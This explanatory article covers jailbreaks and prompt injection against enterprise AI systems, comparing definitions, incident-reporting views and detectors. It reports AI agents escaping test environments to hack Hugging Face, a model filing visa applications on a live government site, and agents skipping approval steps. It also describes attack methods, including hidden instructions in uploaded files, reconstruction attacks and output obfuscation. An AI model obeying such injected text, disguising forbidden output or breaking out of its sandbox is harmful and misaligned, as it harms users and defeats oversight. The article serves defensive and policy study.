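# Jailbreak detection in enterprise AI and when manipulated outputs must be reported

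## What counts as a jailbreak of a deployed model

A jailbreak commonly means a successful attempt to trick a system built on a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, into breaking the rules set by the company running it. Since about 2023, companies have built these models into customer assistants, claims handling and software agents that can look up records and send payments. The rules might limit the system to discussing the company's products or forbid it to disclose one customer's file to another. Some attempts to break them come from users, and others come from outsiders who never open the chat window but whose emails and documents the system processes. Security researchers borrowed the term from phone owners who removed a manufacturer's restrictions from their devices.

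A company that finds a possible jailbreak in its records has to decide whether to only block the user, call in its security team, or notify a regulator. The decision depends on what happened, and published definitions are only a partial guide because standards bodies, security groups and AI laboratories define "jailbreak" differently.

### The parts of an enterprise system

Suppose a customer asks an insurer's assistant when a claim will be paid. Two companies are usually involved in producing the reply. The provider develops a model or AI system and places it on the market. The deployer, here the insurer, uses it in its work or offers it to its customers. The table below lists the parts between the question and the answer, in roughly this order. A guardrail, in the first and sixth rows, is a check outside the model's training that inspects inputs, outputs or actions and can block them.

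| Part | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail on the input | Inspects the message, and sometimes uploaded files, before the model processes them | The provider, for checks built into its service; the deployer, for any it adds |
| Operator's instructions | Set the assistant's role and limits in a standing text, often called the system prompt | The deployer, or a vendor that built the assistant for it |
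| Retrieved documents | Add policy terms, claim files, web pages or uploads to the request | The deployer chooses the sources; outsiders may have written the contents |
| Model | Generates an answer, or a request to use a tool | The provider |
| Tools | Look up records, send emails, change data, make payments | The deployer, which grants the permissions |
| Guardrail on the output | Inspects the answer or action before it takes effect | Provider, deployer or both |
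| Logs | Record messages, retrieved text, answers and tool use | The deployer, for its own application; the provider, for what reaches its servers |

An agent, meaning a system that carries out a task over many steps, goes through the middle rows repeatedly. The model requests a lookup, the result comes back as new text, and the model uses that text to generate its next step. A tool can therefore bring in outside text, as a document store can.

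The operator's instructions, the customer's message and the retrieved documents all reach the model as one run of text. Language models are not good at separating system instructions from user input, according to an SC Media guide. Course notes from Loyola Marymount University compare attacks that exploit this weakness to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equally firm separation, although providers train them to give the operator's instructions priority.

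The provider can retrain the model but does not know what a particular dealer's cars cost or which claim belongs to which customer. The deployer knows these things and, although it cannot retrain the model, can limit what a manipulated model can do. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in the Korean column *AI & LAW*, recommends separating the right to view data from the right to change it, and the right to draft a message from the right to send it. Lee argues that an assistant that summarises documents does not need access to every customer record. Lee also points out that a valid login identifies who has connected but does not establish that the company permits what they are doing.

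Any later judgement about an event depends on the logs. A deployer that stores only the final answers cannot show whether a retrieved document contained hidden instructions.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is input that a user crafts to make a model produce what its safeguards or instructions forbid. Users may wrap a forbidden request in fiction, spread it over many innocent-looking messages, or disguise it in an unusual language or encoding.

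A prompt injection is a set of instructions, placed in a model's input, that overrides the operator's instructions. It is direct when the user supplies the instructions in the conversation, and indirect when they are in a document, web page or email that the system processes. SC Media's examples include a malicious instruction hidden in a file's metadata or inserted into a product review. The person who asks for a summary of that file may be innocent, and may be the person the attack harms.

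The terms overlap because "jailbreak" describes a result, output that someone has forbidden, while "prompt injection" describes how the manipulating text works. Someone who coaxes a model that has no operator instructions into explaining how to build a weapon has jailbroken it, but this is not an injection because there were no operator instructions to displace. Hidden text that makes an email assistant copy a routine message to an extra recipient is an injection, though no safety rule forbids copying people into emails. A user who overrides the operator's rules by typing new ones to get an unauthorised discount has done both.

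Intention is harder to judge. The word "crafts" in the definition of a jailbreak implies that the user meant to get round a rule. A customer who pleads for a refund, and gets one that the rules exclude, has not obviously crafted anything. Neither has an employee who forwards an email containing an ordinary request ("please reply to everyone on this list") that the assistant then carries out. The second example involves the same software failure that an indirect injection exploits, but there is no attacker.

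### Failures without a jailbreak or injection

Many failures of enterprise models involve no attacker. A hallucination, for example, is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its website chatbot's answer to a simple question. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. In an ordinary error, an assistant might quote last year's deductible because nobody removed the old policy from its document store.

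Agents can also break rules when no one has manipulated them. An agent told to clear a backlog of claims might skip an approval step that slows it down. The cause is then the model's training or the task description, and searching the inputs for an attack will find nothing.

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the material from which a model learns. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and users corrupted it in less than 24 hours. Enterprise models do not ordinarily retrain themselves after each chat, so a jailbreak tends to leave the model unchanged and affect a single conversation, unless the system also has a memory that carries text from one session to the next.

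A manipulated output, unlike all these failures, is an answer or action that the system would not have produced without a jailbreak or prompt injection. A company can check this approximately by running the request again with the suspect text removed. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, the company has to run both versions repeatedly and compare the results. If a file leaked, it will often be clear whether manipulation was the cause. But when a price is slightly too low or a risk score is a few points off, manipulation can look like ordinary error until somebody finds the text that caused it.

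### Where published definitions differ

The sharpest disagreement is over whether getting a model to break only its deployer's rules counts as a jailbreak. The model's provider forbids certain outputs to everyone, such as help with weapons, and the deployer adds its own rules, most of them commercial.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes a list of the ten main risks for language model applications. According to SC Media, it treats jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection and uses the term only for techniques that make a model ignore its safety protocols entirely. The Loyola Marymount notes also call jailbreaking a type of prompt injection, and define it as bypassing safety guardrails and content filters. By these definitions, a user who persuades a shop's AI assistant to offer a false discount has committed a prompt injection but probably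 not a jailbreak.

*The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, makes a similar distinction. It describes jailbreaks as attempts to escape the safety behaviour trained into a model, and prompt injections as attacks on the application developer's instructions.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, defines jailbreaking more broadly in ATLAS, its catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS lists jailbreaking separately from prompt injection, and its jailbreak entry covers getting past any controls, restrictions or guardrails on the model. These need not be the provider's, so getting past a car dealer's instructions to the model also counts.

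According to the OECD's summary, NIST's taxonomy sorts attackers' goals by the system property they violate: availability, integrity or privacy. For generative AI it also covers misuse violations, which Cisco describes as attacks meant to produce outputs that could harm others, for instance by prompting a model directly to bypass its defences. Applied to an enterprise assistant, the taxonomy would put a weapons recipe under misuse, a false discount under integrity and a leaked customer file under privacy. It therefore covers breaches of the deployer's rules, though not necessarily in the same category as breaches of the provider's.

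The narrow meaning is probably better for comparing models. Deployers' instructions vary widely in quality, and when a model departs from a vague one, its provider may not have been able to prevent it. If every such departure counted as a jailbreak, the jailbreak rates of two models would depend as much on the instructions as on the models.

A definition limited to breaches of the provider's safety rules leaves out too much for a company running a deployed model. There is no reason for the provider's safety filters to flag a discount or a change of bank details, since both are ordinary business when the right person asks. A company that logged only those breaches would have no record of the events most likely to cost it money or expose its customers. The definition above therefore covers "safeguards or instructions". It also has to include what instructions plainly imply, since few operators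 think to prohibit every unreasonable action in writing.

Invicti (2026), a security vendor, reports that the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list widens the entry on prompt injection to cover attacks that cross between media, such as instructions inside an image, instructions that persist in a system's memory, and the damage an agent can spread through its tools. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency, broadly the risk of giving a system more power to act than its job requires, ranks third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. OWASP also keeps a separate list for agents. According to Respan, another vendor, the first list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the agent list applies once the model has tools, memory between sessions and effects further downstream. Many real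 incidents fall on the boundary, and OWASP advises consulting both lists.

Practitioners put prompt injection first in OWASP's ranking for the third year running despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. For this edition OWASP analysed a collection of actual incidents for the first time, and Invicti says the results did not always match the community vote, which still mainly determines the ranking. The low count alone does not show whether successful injections are rare, companies do not notice them, or companies notice them but do not disclose them.

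### From attempt to consequence

Arguments about jailbreaks often go wrong because one person is counting malicious messages and another is counting damage. Four steps keep these apart.

1. An attempt is a manipulating input, whether or not it worked.
2. A bypass is an attempt that got past the safeguards, including the model's own trained refusals.
3. A manipulated output is the answer or action that results.
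4. A consequence is what that output caused outside the conversation, such as disclosed data, moved money or an injured person.

Each step can occur without the next. If the output guardrail stops a forbidden answer before it reaches the user, the event remains an attempt. If an injected instruction is stored in an assistant's memory for a later session, a bypass has occurred but there is no manipulated output yet. A rude answer read only by the user who prompted it is a manipulated output with no significant consequence.

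The steps can also be months apart and involve different people. Someone may plant text in a document in March, an agent may process it in June, and the loss may appear in an account in July. The user logged in when the agent produces the manipulated output may be a bystander. An investigator who starts from the loss therefore has to work backwards through the logs and may never establish the earlier steps.

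### A car for one dollar

In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a chat assistant on its website that the software vendor Fullpath had built on OpenAI's ChatGPT. A visitor named Chris Bakke instructed it to agree with customers and present its answers as binding. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe SUV. The assistant accepted, and Bakke posted a screenshot that spread widely. Other visitors got it to write computer code.

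No car was sold at that price, and the assistant was removed from the website. The screenshot shows the attempt, the bypass and the manipulated output, which are three of the four steps. The consequences were embarrassment and the loss of a sales tool.

Whether Bakke jailbroke the system depends on the definition. He did not under the narrow meaning, because agreeing to sell a car is harmless in itself and nothing in the exchange resembled content that a provider's safety rules forbid. His direct prompt injection was also a jailbreak under the broad meaning, because no dealer's instructions could reasonably be read as allowing such a sale. Three companies were involved in the system, but only the dealership could say with authority what the car should cost.

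### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea rejects the accusation. The next day, Binance's *Security Incident Update* pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. A longer report on 3 November described a months-long campaign in which an internal AI tool played a part.

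Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, recounts the attack using Binance's report. In June, an engineer on the wallet team clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a common software installer. Binance noticed, replaced the machine and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer and his colleagues did. In September, a second engineer ("Engineer B" in the report) interviewed for an invented job and downloaded an "assignment" to his work computer. It contained malicious code that his security software missed.

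On 20 October the attacker used Engineer B's computer to get into the internal AI tool, then used the tool to compromise the machines of two wallet engineers. One machine held an access token that let its holder deploy new software. Nine days later the attacker used that access to run a malicious script. Five of Binance's internet-connected wallets sent out 233.46 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026).

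How the attacker misused the AI tool remains unclear. Muncaster and the Reuters report both say that the attacker used it to reach the two engineers' machines, but neither says what the tool was for, what the attacker entered into it, or whether it did anything its instructions forbade. There are at least three possible explanations. The attacker may have used Engineer B's access to operate the tool within its normal permissions. The attacker may have manipulated it through crafted input, which would make this a jailbreak or prompt injection. Or the attacker may have altered the tool's software, which Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling" could mean. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests the controls were too loose, though a company would probably do the same in all three cases.

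Ori Segal, who runs a company that sells software for spotting suspicious activity in video calls, considers Binance's AI tool the only new element in the attack. "The new thing here is not that the attacker had AI," he told the newspaper in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, but that the victim had it. The poisoned installer, fake recruiter, stolen credentials and overly broad deployment permission were all familiar methods, and Segal said none of them required a model. His account leaves open how the attacker got the tool to do what they wanted. Binance plans to invite independent experts to review its findings but has given no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

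Published accounts do not establish that the largest loss so far associated with a company's internal AI tool involved a jailbreak. The consequence is certain, but the accounts describe neither an attempt to manipulate the model nor a successful bypass. An attacker with an employee's login may not need to trick the model, and a detector that examines only the wording of requests could miss the attack.

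### Four events at an insurer

Four simple invented cases are useful for comparing definitions, detectors and laws, because real cases rarely come with complete facts. They take place at an insurer with customers in the European Union and the United States. The insurer deploys a customer assistant that runs on another company's model and can open claim files and change customers' details. A second system, also built on a language model, processes health insurance applications and gives each applicant a risk score.

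- Event A: A customer manipulates the assistant into insulting the insurer and posts a screenshot of the reply online.
- Event B: A file uploaded to the assistant contains hidden text. The text makes the assistant reveal another customer's claim.
- Event C: Somebody manipulates the assistant into changing the account details for a payout. The insurer stops the service for six hours.
- Event D: Application papers for health insurance contain hidden text that shifts the risk scores of several hundred people.

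## Four views of when a manipulated output is an incident

All four of the insurer's events include a manipulated output, but the insurer's staff could disagree about which are incidents. Whoever runs the chat service might block the customer in event A and take no further action. The security team would open a file on events B and C. A compliance officer might worry most about the risk scores in event D, and an engineer might want to warn other companies that use the same model.

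These reactions correspond to four positions in the published debate: the misuse view, the security view, the harm view and the near-miss view. Few organisations hold only one, and the texts that express them serve different purposes. The rules of a bug bounty set out which flaws a company will pay outsiders to report, while a statute sets out what the company must disclose. A company can still want reports that it refuses to pay for.

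### The misuse view

People who hold the misuse view point out that users constantly try to manipulate public AI services and that no safeguard stops every attempt. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible" for any model. On this view, a user who coaxes forbidden text out of a model has violated the terms of use but has not broken into a system, since they used their own account and saw only what the model generated for them. People who hold this view think the company should block the user, count the event and patch the weakness.

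Anthropic did much of this in June 2026, after Amazon researchers got past the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one.

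Holders of this view care much more about what the attacker gained than about the failure of a safeguard. Scoring on Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which runs from 0 to 4, starts with how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what available tools already allow. If it adds nothing, the score is 0. One of the scale's examples is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model would have scored high for finding the flaw before anyone else could, but doing the same thing today scores 0 because every scanner detects it.

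The US government responded to the Amazon report by imposing export controls on 12 June, three days after the model's release and before anyone had agreed on the report's severity. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it withdrew the model from everyone until 1 July. Its tests then showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the US think tank CNAS, argues that jailbreaks should surprise nobody and that "what matters is the degree of risk". It recommends a standing official process to reproduce and grade them. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, so a developer can hold the misuse view about most jailbreaks and make an exception for the worst.

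Bug bounty rules are similar. OpenAI (2026) excludes from its safety bounty any jailbreak that only makes a model rude or extracts what a search engine would easily find. Google does not consider a reward programme "the right format" for content-related issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, though it invites users to report them inside its products. Both companies do pay when the victim is someone other than the attacker. OpenAI accepts reports of planted text that hijacks another person's agent and leaks their data, provided the attack works at least half the time. Google's highest reward is for attacks that alter a victim's account or data. An attack like event B could therefore qualify for a reward, but event A would not.

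The premise that every model can be bypassed needs some qualification, because some models are much harder to bypass than others. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI reports running several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models to look for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. A model that withstands one set of tools may still be vulnerable to other attacks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol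 to help with cyberattacks. Still, a provider whose model breaks for under $300 cannot blame a weakness common to all models when others withstood the same tests.

The misuse view fits direct jailbreaks best. In an indirect injection, the logged-in user may be the victim, so blocking them punishes the wrong person. Anthropic's scale also measures help given to hackers, so it is little use to an insurer whose assistant has changed the bank details for a payout.

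### The security view

On the security view, a manipulated output is an incident when it compromises confidentiality (only authorised people see the data), integrity (nobody alters data or systems without authority) or availability (the service works when people need it). Security teams traditionally sort events by these three properties.

In *When the Playbook Breaks*, written for the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues at Deloitte Italy (2026) apply this test to AI systems and to the data and tools those systems can reach. They want companies to add AI events to their incident categories because ordinary monitoring misses them. An attacker who talks a chatbot into revealing another customer's data may need no malware or stolen password, and the network logs show a successful request. They would also rate severity partly by what the manipulated system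 could have reached. An assistant that revealed one claim file but could open all of them is a more serious case than one that could open only that file.

Their definition covers only attacks that use AI-specific methods and that traditional security systems cannot identify. The older test has no such limit. If the attacker in the Binance theft simply operated the internal AI tool with Engineer B's access, the narrower definition would leave out the tool's part in the theft. The older test is better for deciding whom to notify, since customers whose files have leaked are no better off if the thief used a password instead of an AI-specific attack.

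Some lawyers reach a similar conclusion from data protection law. In *AI in Business Operations*, the Austrian law firm E+H writes that a successful jailbreak is not automatically a data protection incident, but may become one when somebody accesses, alters or discloses personal data without authorisation. The firm also warns companies against classifying such events as mere "model errors", because one manipulated prompt can quickly lead to a data breach.

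Microsoft combines the misuse and security views by keeping two lists. The first covers prompt injection, which Microsoft rates by its effect on security. An injection that steals another user's data, or takes privileged actions on that user's behalf, is rated critical if the victim doesn't have to click anything and important if they do. The second list covers hate speech, weapons instructions and other forbidden content, which Microsoft may decide to investigate but doesn't rate for severity. The same prompt to the same assistant could therefore fall on either list, depending on the output.

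The best argument for the security view is that companies can apply it with the response teams and breach procedures they already have. An investigator with adequate logs can often establish that a file reached the wrong person without first determining what the attacker intended or whether the attack counts as a jailbreak.

### The harm view

Lawmakers have mostly based reporting requirements on an incident's consequences. The EU's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In the United States, California has a reporting law for developers of frontier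 models (the most capable general-purpose models), and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, call California's definition of a reportable incident narrow and say the other two states use essentially the same one.

An authority has a limited number of inspectors, who can do little about an insulting chatbot but can order a dangerous system off the market. Harm is also often easier to establish than its cause. The insurer in event D may never find out whether hidden text or an outdated table shifted a particular score, but under a harm trigger it can consider the people affected without knowing. The same rule covers jailbreaks, hallucinations and ordinary errors.

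Reporting rules in other industries offer some support. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that mandatory reporting generally applies to severe harm. Hospitals, for example, must report severe incidents to state agencies, and airlines must report certain accidents. Wei and Heim also warn that setting the threshold too low can overwhelm a reporting system with reports that may not be useful.

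A high threshold is also difficult to apply, because companies have to know when they have crossed it. DLA Piper notes broad industry criticism of the AI Act's vague or undefined terms. Wei and Heim describe how US carmakers exploited unclear rules on handing over documents about safety defects. The carmakers denied that the defects existed or that they concerned safety, and one later recalled its vehicles for the problems investigators had identified.

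According to the law firm Hunton, the European Commission says the Act's reporting duty is meant to promote early detection of risks, accountability, swift intervention and public confidence. A report made after an injury can serve the last three aims well, but it detects the risk early only for people the same fault has not yet affected.

### The near-miss view

Holders of the near-miss view would count the bypass itself as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. Thousands of companies may build on one model, so a technique that works against one customer's assistant may work against the others. If the first company to notice doesn't report it, the others get no warning.

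In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that organisations that receive such warnings do not pass them on by default, so a person who discovers a flaw affecting many models has to report it to every developer separately, on forms that ask for different things. Their tool accepts reports of flaws, hazards and incidents, and can send one report to several recipients. They define an incident as a real event that has resulted in "harm, loss, or policy violations". Read literally, this definition includes event A, since the insurer's policy presumably forbids its assistant to insult anyone.

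Wei and Heim use statistics to argue that an organisation that examines only harmful events has very few cases to learn from. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to 1.

The comparison with hospitals has limits. Wei and Heim exclude security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, a category that covers many jailbreaks and injections. A detailed report of a working jailbreak can also teach others how to repeat it, unlike a nurse's report of a mislabelled drug. Wei and Heim contrast safety hazards, which people must share in order to learn, with security weaknesses, which are risky to share. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose to manage the risk through an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected developers at the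 same time, give them a limited period for repairs and then let the researcher publish.

Their other argument is that developers should not be the only judges of their own failures. Developers grade jailbreak reports by rules they often keep private, and they have a reason to play down anything that embarrasses them. One researcher's account illustrates how a serious warning can go unread. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

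Recent events involving agents that nobody had manipulated support the same view. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website. The State Department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force evidently thought the government should hear of an event even if it injured no one.

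Only some bypasses are useful for others to know about. If the hidden text in event B worked because of how the model handles instructions, other customers of the same provider need to know. But if it worked because the insurer had given its assistant access to every claim file, the weakness is mainly the insurer's.

### Can a company recognise a successful manipulation?

The views depend on detection to different degrees. A harm report can start with an injured person, and a security investigation can start with a customer who received someone else's file. But a company that wants to count misuse or report near misses has to find bypasses that left no visible damage.

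Meghnagi and colleagues explain that detection is hard because attackers can phrase a request in endless ways. A model's answers also vary, so a company has to rely mainly on its logs. They recommend watching for patterns, such as a burst of refusals followed by a completed request. They open with the scenario of a company that discovers an injection attack three weeks after it began. The insurer learns of event A because the customer posts a screenshot, but it may never learn of event D.

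The most useful evidence would be a test on real company traffic, with people also checking a random sample of the messages the detector let through, which is needed to estimate how many bypasses it missed. If detectors caught most bypasses and raised few false alarms, holders of the misuse view would find it harder to dismiss bypasses as background noise, and routine near-miss reporting would become practical. Poor results should lead supporters of near-miss reporting to favour a narrower scheme for flaws that a researcher has already reproduced.

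### Is a changed output itself a loss of integrity?

Every manipulated output has been changed, so if change alone counts as a loss of integrity, every successful jailbreak is a security incident, including the insult in event A, and the misuse view has no cases left to cover. If integrity concerns only stored data and the system's operation, event C qualifies because the assistant changed an account record, while event D is debatable.

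Published practice does not settle the matter. NIST's integrity category would cover a false discount, which supports the broad reading. Microsoft lists output manipulation among the possible impacts of prompt injection, but under its bounty rules an injection with no security impact on anyone except the attacker typically earns nothing.

Asking who relies on the output seems more sensible. Nobody relies on an insult that a customer provoked and then posted. But a risk score goes into an applicant's file, and an underwriter or another program acts on it, so a false score has the same effect as a falsified record. On that reasoning, event D is a loss of integrity and event A is not.

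Information about what happens to outputs after the model generates them would change people's views. Meghnagi and colleagues advise companies to map which other systems rely on a model's outputs. If such maps showed that most outputs go straight into records and payments, holders of the misuse view would have to concede that changing the text often changes data. If people check nearly all outputs before they are used, the case for calling every altered answer a security incident would be weaker. A ruling by a court or regulator could settle the legal question sooner, though only for the law it addresses.

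### Do harm thresholds catch the events that matter?

The best recent test came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the AI governance research group GovAI. Fischer and Presta add that no such breakout has clearly met the standard in any of the three state laws.

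Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that EU law required OpenAI to report the breach, but that future incidents may not be reportable. Fischer and Presta, however, consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report, because the breach caused no deaths, critical infrastructure failures or serious property damage. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but is not binding. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

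No one had jailbroken the agents. But a threshold based on consequences doesn't depend on the cause, so a jailbreak that led to the same breach would raise the same doubts.

Someone who favours harm thresholds can answer that the laws worked as intended, since no one was injured and the public learned of the breach anyway. But the company disclosed the breach voluntarily, and a less forthcoming one could have kept it secret. Event D exposes a different gap, because each applicant sees only one score and has no reason to suspect it. A harm spread over several hundred people may therefore produce no complaint.

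To resolve the disagreement, researchers would have to track events below the thresholds and count how many later led to serious harm through the same weakness. Lawmakers would have good reason to lower the threshold if serious harms usually followed unreported bypasses, but near-miss reports would be a poor use of an authority's time if most serious harms came without such warnings. Nobody can do this study properly now because companies do not have to record the smaller events in a common form.

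### Would more reports improve safety?

Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's 2023 study of US states that required companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the state attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. These figures concern breaches that had already happened, so they support the security and harm views more directly than the near-miss view.

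Voluntary reporting of near misses has a mixed record. A scheme succeeded in US aviation, but a close copy for the railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Fear of liability could produce a similar result in AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a model's risks might help plaintiffs prove negligence, which gives a developer a reason to leave a report unanswered. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may reassure some companies, but it does not stop a claimant from using the facts in a report.

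Supporters of near-miss reporting need to show that a report from one company led others to fix the same weakness before anyone exploited it. Tools that send one report to several developers could supply the dates needed to check this. A growing number of reports would prove little by itself. Supporters should become less confident if there is evidence that attackers copied techniques from shared reports, or that staff who had to process trivial reports overlooked a serious one.

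## How detectors look for manipulated inputs and outputs

Detectors have to pick out a few suspicious messages among thousands of ordinary ones. Most compute a score and compare it with a threshold that the developer or deployer sets in advance. They differ mainly in what they compute the score from. A detector that processes only the customer's typed message will miss an instruction hidden in an uploaded PDF, and one that processes only the assistant's answer may let through an accurate summary of another customer's claim.

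### Perplexity filters

The simplest detectors look for text that does not resemble ordinary language. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is on average. For a prompt of n tokens:

log perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability of token xᵢ given all the tokens before it. "When will you pay my claim?" has low perplexity, and a string of random symbols has high perplexity.

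Perplexity filtering suits attacks in which a program writes the jailbreak, a kind that became prominent in 2023. The program adds a string of tokens to a forbidden request, swaps tokens one by one, and keeps the swaps that make the model more likely to comply. The result usually looks like gibberish. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two filters against such strings on five small models. One computed perplexity over the whole prompt. The other computed it over stretches of ten tokens, so that a short burst of gibberish would stand out even in a long, fluent message. Both caught nearly every attack. When the researchers changed the attacking program to favour fluency as well as compliance, almost all of its strings could pass the first filter, but only about 20% passed the second, and the attack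 became much less effective.

The filters also flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions on average. Jain and colleagues considered that too many to block, so they suggested sending flagged prompts to other checks instead.

A jailbreak written in plain sentences contains no gibberish to detect. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google study, reports the same pattern for malicious emails that an assistant retrieves. Perplexity filtering worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. The filter adds little computation because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. But the hidden text in event B could be a polite English sentence asking for the details of another claim, which would have normal perplexity.

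### Classifiers on the input or the output

To catch fluent attacks, a detector has to respond to what a text means. Developers train a classifier on many harmless and harmful examples, adjusting it until its scores separate the two. The classifier is often a language model itself, usually smaller than the one it guards.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, first described in 2025, are the best-documented example. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed, such as help with college chemistry homework, and what is not, such as help making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. Anthropic used the rules to generate artificial examples for training two classifiers. One checked each prompt, and the other checked the answer as the model produced it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers reduced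 the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7%.

Attackers exploited the fact that the two classifiers worked separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past them. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, for example by scattering its words through a long computer program, and tells the model to put them together. The input classifier finds no forbidden question in the prompt. In an output obfuscation attack, the user tells the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the output classifier receives text that resembles a recipe.

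Disguises of this kind tend to make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of the attacks on graduate-level science questions, where Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Its score fell to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. The attacks are therefore less useful to someone who wants expert help, but the difference between the two scores suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

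### Scoring the answer together with its prompt

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then the answer, a batch of tokens at a time, with the whole conversation available. The phrase "food flavorings" looks harmless in an answer on its own, but much less so when the prompt has defined it as code for a reagent. Reading the prompt and answer together also helps against scattered questions, because the model often reassembles the pieces at the start of its answer, in a form that resembles the ciphers the classifier has learned to block.

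Anthropic compared the designs by red-teaming, in which people attack a system at its owner's request. Participants were offered up to $35,000 to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

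Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers (0.01871 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (0.00885 per thousand). Attackers used four methods to get answers to all eight questions from the older system, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own estimates. Only one method achieved this against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

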